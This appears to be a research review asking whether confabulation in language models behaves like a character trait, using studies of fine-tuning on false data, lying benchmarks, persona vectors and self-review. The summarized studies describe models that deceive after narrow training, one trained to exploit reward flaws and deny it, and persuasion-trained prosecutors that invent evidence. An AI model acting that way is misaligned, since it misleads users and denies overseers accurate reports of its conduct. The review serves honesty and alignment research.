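If training examples are evidence about who is speaking, as Marks and colleagues argue, bad advice suggests a careless or malicious speaker. A true but unfamiliar fact, such as the birthplace of an obscure painter, suggests nothing bad about the speaker. Training on either can make a model state more falsehoods, but the effects need not spread in the same way.

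Bayes' rule shows how large the difference could be. Let b be the probability that an answer is true, as far as the model can tell. An honest, well-informed speaker then gives that answer with probability b. Let g be the probability that a speaker who makes up plausible answers would give it. Each training example changes the odds between the two speakers:

$$\frac{P(\text{inventor}\mid\text{answer})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{answer})} = \frac{P(\text{inventor})}{P(\text{honest})}\cdot\frac{g}{b}.$$

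If the painter could have come from any of 50 towns, b and g are both about 2%, so the odds that the speaker is making things up stay the same. If an example instead puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and b is one in a million while g is one in a thousand, those odds rise a thousandfold.

Stating an unfamiliar fact suggests that the speaker knows a lot, and Gao pointed out in 2021 that a model imitating a speaker who knows more than it does has to guess. Confabulation could therefore come from imitating a well-informed character, without dishonesty.

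### Training against what a model believes

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether the harm from false training data depends on how strongly the model disbelieves it. They had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For example, a mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on one level at a time.

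The training data contained nothing overtly harmful, but in mathematics the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them.

The researchers next taught the model one false fact at a time, using 12 facts on which it strongly favored the true version. They produced two sets of training answers for each fact. For one set, they told a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false version was true. They left these instructions out of the training data, which contained only questions and answers.

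Both sets taught the model to state the falsehood, but the second caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This may be because the model mostly represented the false version as true after training on the second set, as measured by a truth probe. Within the first set, misalignment rose with how strongly the model still represented the real fact as true, with a correlation of 0.96 excluding one outlier.

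A model's character thus seems to change most when training makes it keep contradicting what it still represents as true. When a model confabulates, it has no settled answer to contradict. If this pattern extends to unfamiliar facts, training on them should cause little misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test this, since they chose facts for which the model already had a firm answer and excluded events after its training cutoff. Their two sets of answers also differed in wording, which may account for part of the effect.

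### Do bad examples make a model lie or confabulate?

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, looked for dishonesty after narrow training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, and trained other copies on correct versions of the same data. The table shows how often Llama deceived on DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model's final answer contradicts its reasoning. The rate before fine-tuning was 27%.

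| Subject of training | Correct data | Subtly wrong data | Severely wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25% | 32% | 27% |
| Mathematics | 24% | 24% | 31% |
| Medicine | 22% | 29% | 34% |

The pattern is uneven, since subtle flaws in code did more harm than severe ones. The effect was larger on part of MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of lying under pressure, where Llama's honesty score was 57 after correct mathematics and 34 after wrong mathematics.

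A small share of bad examples was sometimes enough to lower a model's honesty score. Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical advice into 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. When the bad advice made up 1% of the mix, the smallest share for which they report an effect, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score on the same part of MASK fell 25% below its original level, and Llama's fell 8%.

The evidence from DeceptionBench is weaker. Qwen's deception rate rose from 19% to 23% when 2% of the data was bad advice, but the published percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the increase is seven answers. Llama's rate did not clearly rise until bad advice made up 30% of the data, and at 50% it was almost back to its level without bad advice.

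Both tests measure knowing deception. In one example from MASK, a model assures customers that a product is healthy, although its neutral answer is that investigators found harmful substances in it. A model that invents a birthplace for an unknown painter has no belief to contradict, so neither test would catch it. Hu and colleagues' results show that bad advice on one subject can make a model lie more about others, but they don't show that it makes the model confabulate more.

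*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies fabrication, but not confabulation, as a way of deceiving people. An invented statistic could be either, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

### Playing a character without believing it

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a language model can play a character without coming to share the character's beliefs. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to speak as 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether.

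A probe scored these statements on a scale where 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. The researchers also had the model assert each claim, objected that many experts disagree, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. They ran the same tests, mostly with falsehoods on morally charged subjects, on a copy of the model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

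| Training | Shift toward "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on 300 in-character answers changed what the model said but barely changed how it represented the claims. Training on bad medical advice changed those representations more, and it did so on subjects far from medicine. The largest shifts were for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators.

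The figure of 0.28 is an average over only those two kinds of statement, so it overstates the overall change. The results for neutral statements and ordinary facts hardly changed. The misaligned model represented a wide range of charged claims differently, but it had not become worse at separating true from false in general. This is evidence against the idea that misalignment might cause confabulation by making the model represent every plausible falsehood as true.

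Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. The characters and the misaligned model were also tested on different statements. Behavior and representations don't always change to the same degree either. The more thorough character training made the model defend its claims about as often as the misaligned model did, but its representations shifted less than half as much. And since the model could already judge most of these claims, the study doesn't show what happens with questions it can't answer.

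### Fabricated statistics are an exception

If inventing facts belonged to the same trait as flattery and cheating, a model that learned to notice one in its own answers should also notice the others. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Split Personality Training*. They added a small set of weights that stay off while a model answers a user. Switching them on afterward makes the model review its answer and mark it pass or fail. The training examples covered up to 11 topics, including flattery, unethical instructions and fabricated statistics.

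The skill mostly transferred to topics left out of the training data. Qwen3-14B's reviews were right 91% of the time on those topics, compared with 94% on topics in the training data. The researchers also tried the method on a Llama model whose developers had trained it to exploit flaws in its reward and deny doing so. That model had never admitted to the behavior, but its reviews identified 96% of cases, even when the review training had left out every related topic.

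Fabricated statistics were the exception, as models detected them very poorly unless the review training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that flattery and cheating involve knowingly acting against the user, whereas a model may invent a figure without internally representing it as false. To notice the invention, the model would have to distinguish making something up from retrieving it from memory, and making that distinction may be a separate process.

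The experiment doesn't test that explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reviews used for training. It could see which prompt had produced each answer, but not whether the answering model had any basis for its figures. Its labels may therefore have been less reliable for statistics than for flattery, which is easier to see in the text.

Still, models did detect fabricated statistics when the review training included them, so the activations or the wording must contain some clue. Training on other kinds of misbehavior didn't teach the models to use that clue, which is evidence that fabricating statistics is at least partly separate from those other kinds.

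### Invented evidence in court

Training for persuasion seems to have produced both deliberate and unrecognized fabrications. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three rounds to convince another model acting as a juror. The reward was mainly the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction. The researchers prompted the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

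With a skeptical juror, claims of invented evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. In an 1804 case about a killing during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the prosecutor claimed without basis that nobody had reported a phantom that night.

The models also invented more in two games they had not trained on, selling a house and giving advice on nutrition. The subjects were new, but the task was still persuasion, so this doesn't show that the models would invent more when answering factual questions. In the courtroom, false information was among the tactics most closely associated with a change in the juror's belief, so inventing evidence helped the models persuade there, but it might not help elsewhere.

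To tell deception from error, Wei and colleagues showed the models claims that they or other copies had invented, and asked whether each was a fact of the case. They asked some of these questions outside the trial and others in the middle of it, after replaying the conversation up to that point. The models accepted some claims and rejected others, but accepted more while in the prosecutor's role. Copies from later in training also accepted more of the same claims than earlier copies did.

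Wei and colleagues conclude that both deception and hallucination contributed. The claims the model rejected when asked are the best candidates for deception, although it may not have recognized them as false while writing. The accepted claims are harder to interpret because every claim in the test was false. A model that had become more likely to call any claim true would get the same score as one that could no longer tell real evidence from invented evidence. The model also had the list of evidence throughout, so even the inventions it failed to recognize aren't strictly confabulations.

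After extra training on true and false claims, the models identified nearly all the fabrications in a test but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. Penalizing those tactics cut their number by more than half but did not clearly improve the models' ability to recognize fabrications. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, and false claims were harder to remove. Recognizing fabrications and refraining from them therefore seem to be separate skills, much like monitoring and control.

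### Does a "hallucination direction" make it a trait?

Researchers can also look for traits in a model's activations. A persona vector is the difference between the average activations in responses that show a trait and in responses that don't:

$$v = \overline{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \overline{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations as it writes should strengthen the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that the original work on persona vectors identified three, for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

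In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits. In Qwen3-8B, hallucination was among the five that increased most when they added each trait's vector, along with exaggeration and impoliteness. But they didn't compare these vectors with random ones of the same size, and adding almost any large vector might make a model less accurate.

Another problem is that Zeng and colleagues constructed the vector using responses from a model instructed to display the trait. A model that makes things up on request is playing a role, and its activations may differ from those of a model that lacks a fact and doesn't detect that it lacks it.

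In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found usable persona vectors after only 0.22% of OLMo 3 7B's pre-training, and these vectors could still steer the finished assistant. This supports the idea that later training draws on characters the model learned in pre-training.

The study covered four traits, evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor, but not hallucination. We can't assume that hallucination would develop in the same way, because each of the four developed differently. The vector for evil reached nearly its full effect early in pre-training, while the one for humor still barely worked at the end.

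Even a vector that reliably increased fabrication would not show that ordinary training increases fabrication by moving a model along it. To check that, researchers have to measure the change in average activations that training causes, Δ, and compare its direction with v:

$$\cos(\Delta, v) = \frac{\Delta\cdot v}{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If the cosine is 1, training has the same effect as adding the vector. If it is near 0, training has increased fabrication in some other way, for example by disturbing stored facts.

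The training method can affect how a model's traits change. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training a small set of added weights on insecure code moved Qwen2.5-32B toward a misalignment direction, while training all the weights on the same code moved it slightly away. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that small and medium amounts of training on harmless mathematics problems had little clear effect on Llama 3.1 8B's scores for darker traits such as Machiavellianism. With more training, the scores drifted less under methods that keep a model close to its earlier behavior than under other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning. These tests didn't cover hallucination.

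The direction can also depend on the training data. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from several copies of OLMo 3.1. The directions from the copies trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical copy made it more misaligned. If misalignment has no single direction, fabrication may not have one either.

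The most relevant measurements come from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, who tested a model trained on wrong answers for eight traits, including hallucination. It had moved furthest toward dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. In their experiment with single facts, they instead ran the training data through the original model to measure the data itself. False data scored higher than true data on the hallucination vector, by a wider margin than on any other vector. But the two sets of false answers had similar scores, although training on one caused more misalignment. The vector seems to detect false content without predicting how training on it will change a model's character.

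Another kind of internal trace depended on wording. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes could tell the two conditions apart almost perfectly, and for four of the models they also worked on a second dataset. But they fell to near chance on reworded versions of the original questions, whereas a stable trait should survive rewording. Steering also gave no reliable evidence that the trace caused wrong answers.

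### Which inventions look like a trait?

Confabulation looks most like a trait when a model invents claims it would reject if asked neutrally. Training on bad examples and rewarding persuasion both increased false statements on subjects outside the training, and some of these statements contradicted what the model said or represented elsewhere. Like flattery and lying, such inventions depend on the kind of speaker the model is imitating or on what its training has rewarded.

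Some errors come only from a missing fact, which no change of character can supply. A model that doesn't know where an obscure painter was born may have no signal that the town it names is wrong. The number of such gaps depends on what the model learned and retained, so we expect it to vary by subject even if the model's character stays the same.

A model that lacks a fact can still decline to answer, so willingness to answer could be a trait even though ignorance isn't. A cautious character and a bluffing one could know equally little about the painter, and only the bluffer would name a town. The "over-compliance" that Gao, Chen and colleagues proposed to explain their H-Neurons would be a trait of this kind, but their experiments didn't establish it.

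The studies of misaligned models described above didn't measure this willingness. Researchers could measure it by training one copy of a model on bad medical advice and another on good advice, then asking both about invented festivals and court rulings, with "I don't know" as an acceptable answer. They would also need to ask about real festivals and rulings, to check whether a copy had become more willing to answer every question or worse at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

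If the badly advised copy invented more festivals, the researchers could ask it in a fresh conversation whether they exist. If it answered that it had never heard of them, that would suggest it had been bluffing, while a yes would suggest that it couldn't tell its inventions from its memories.
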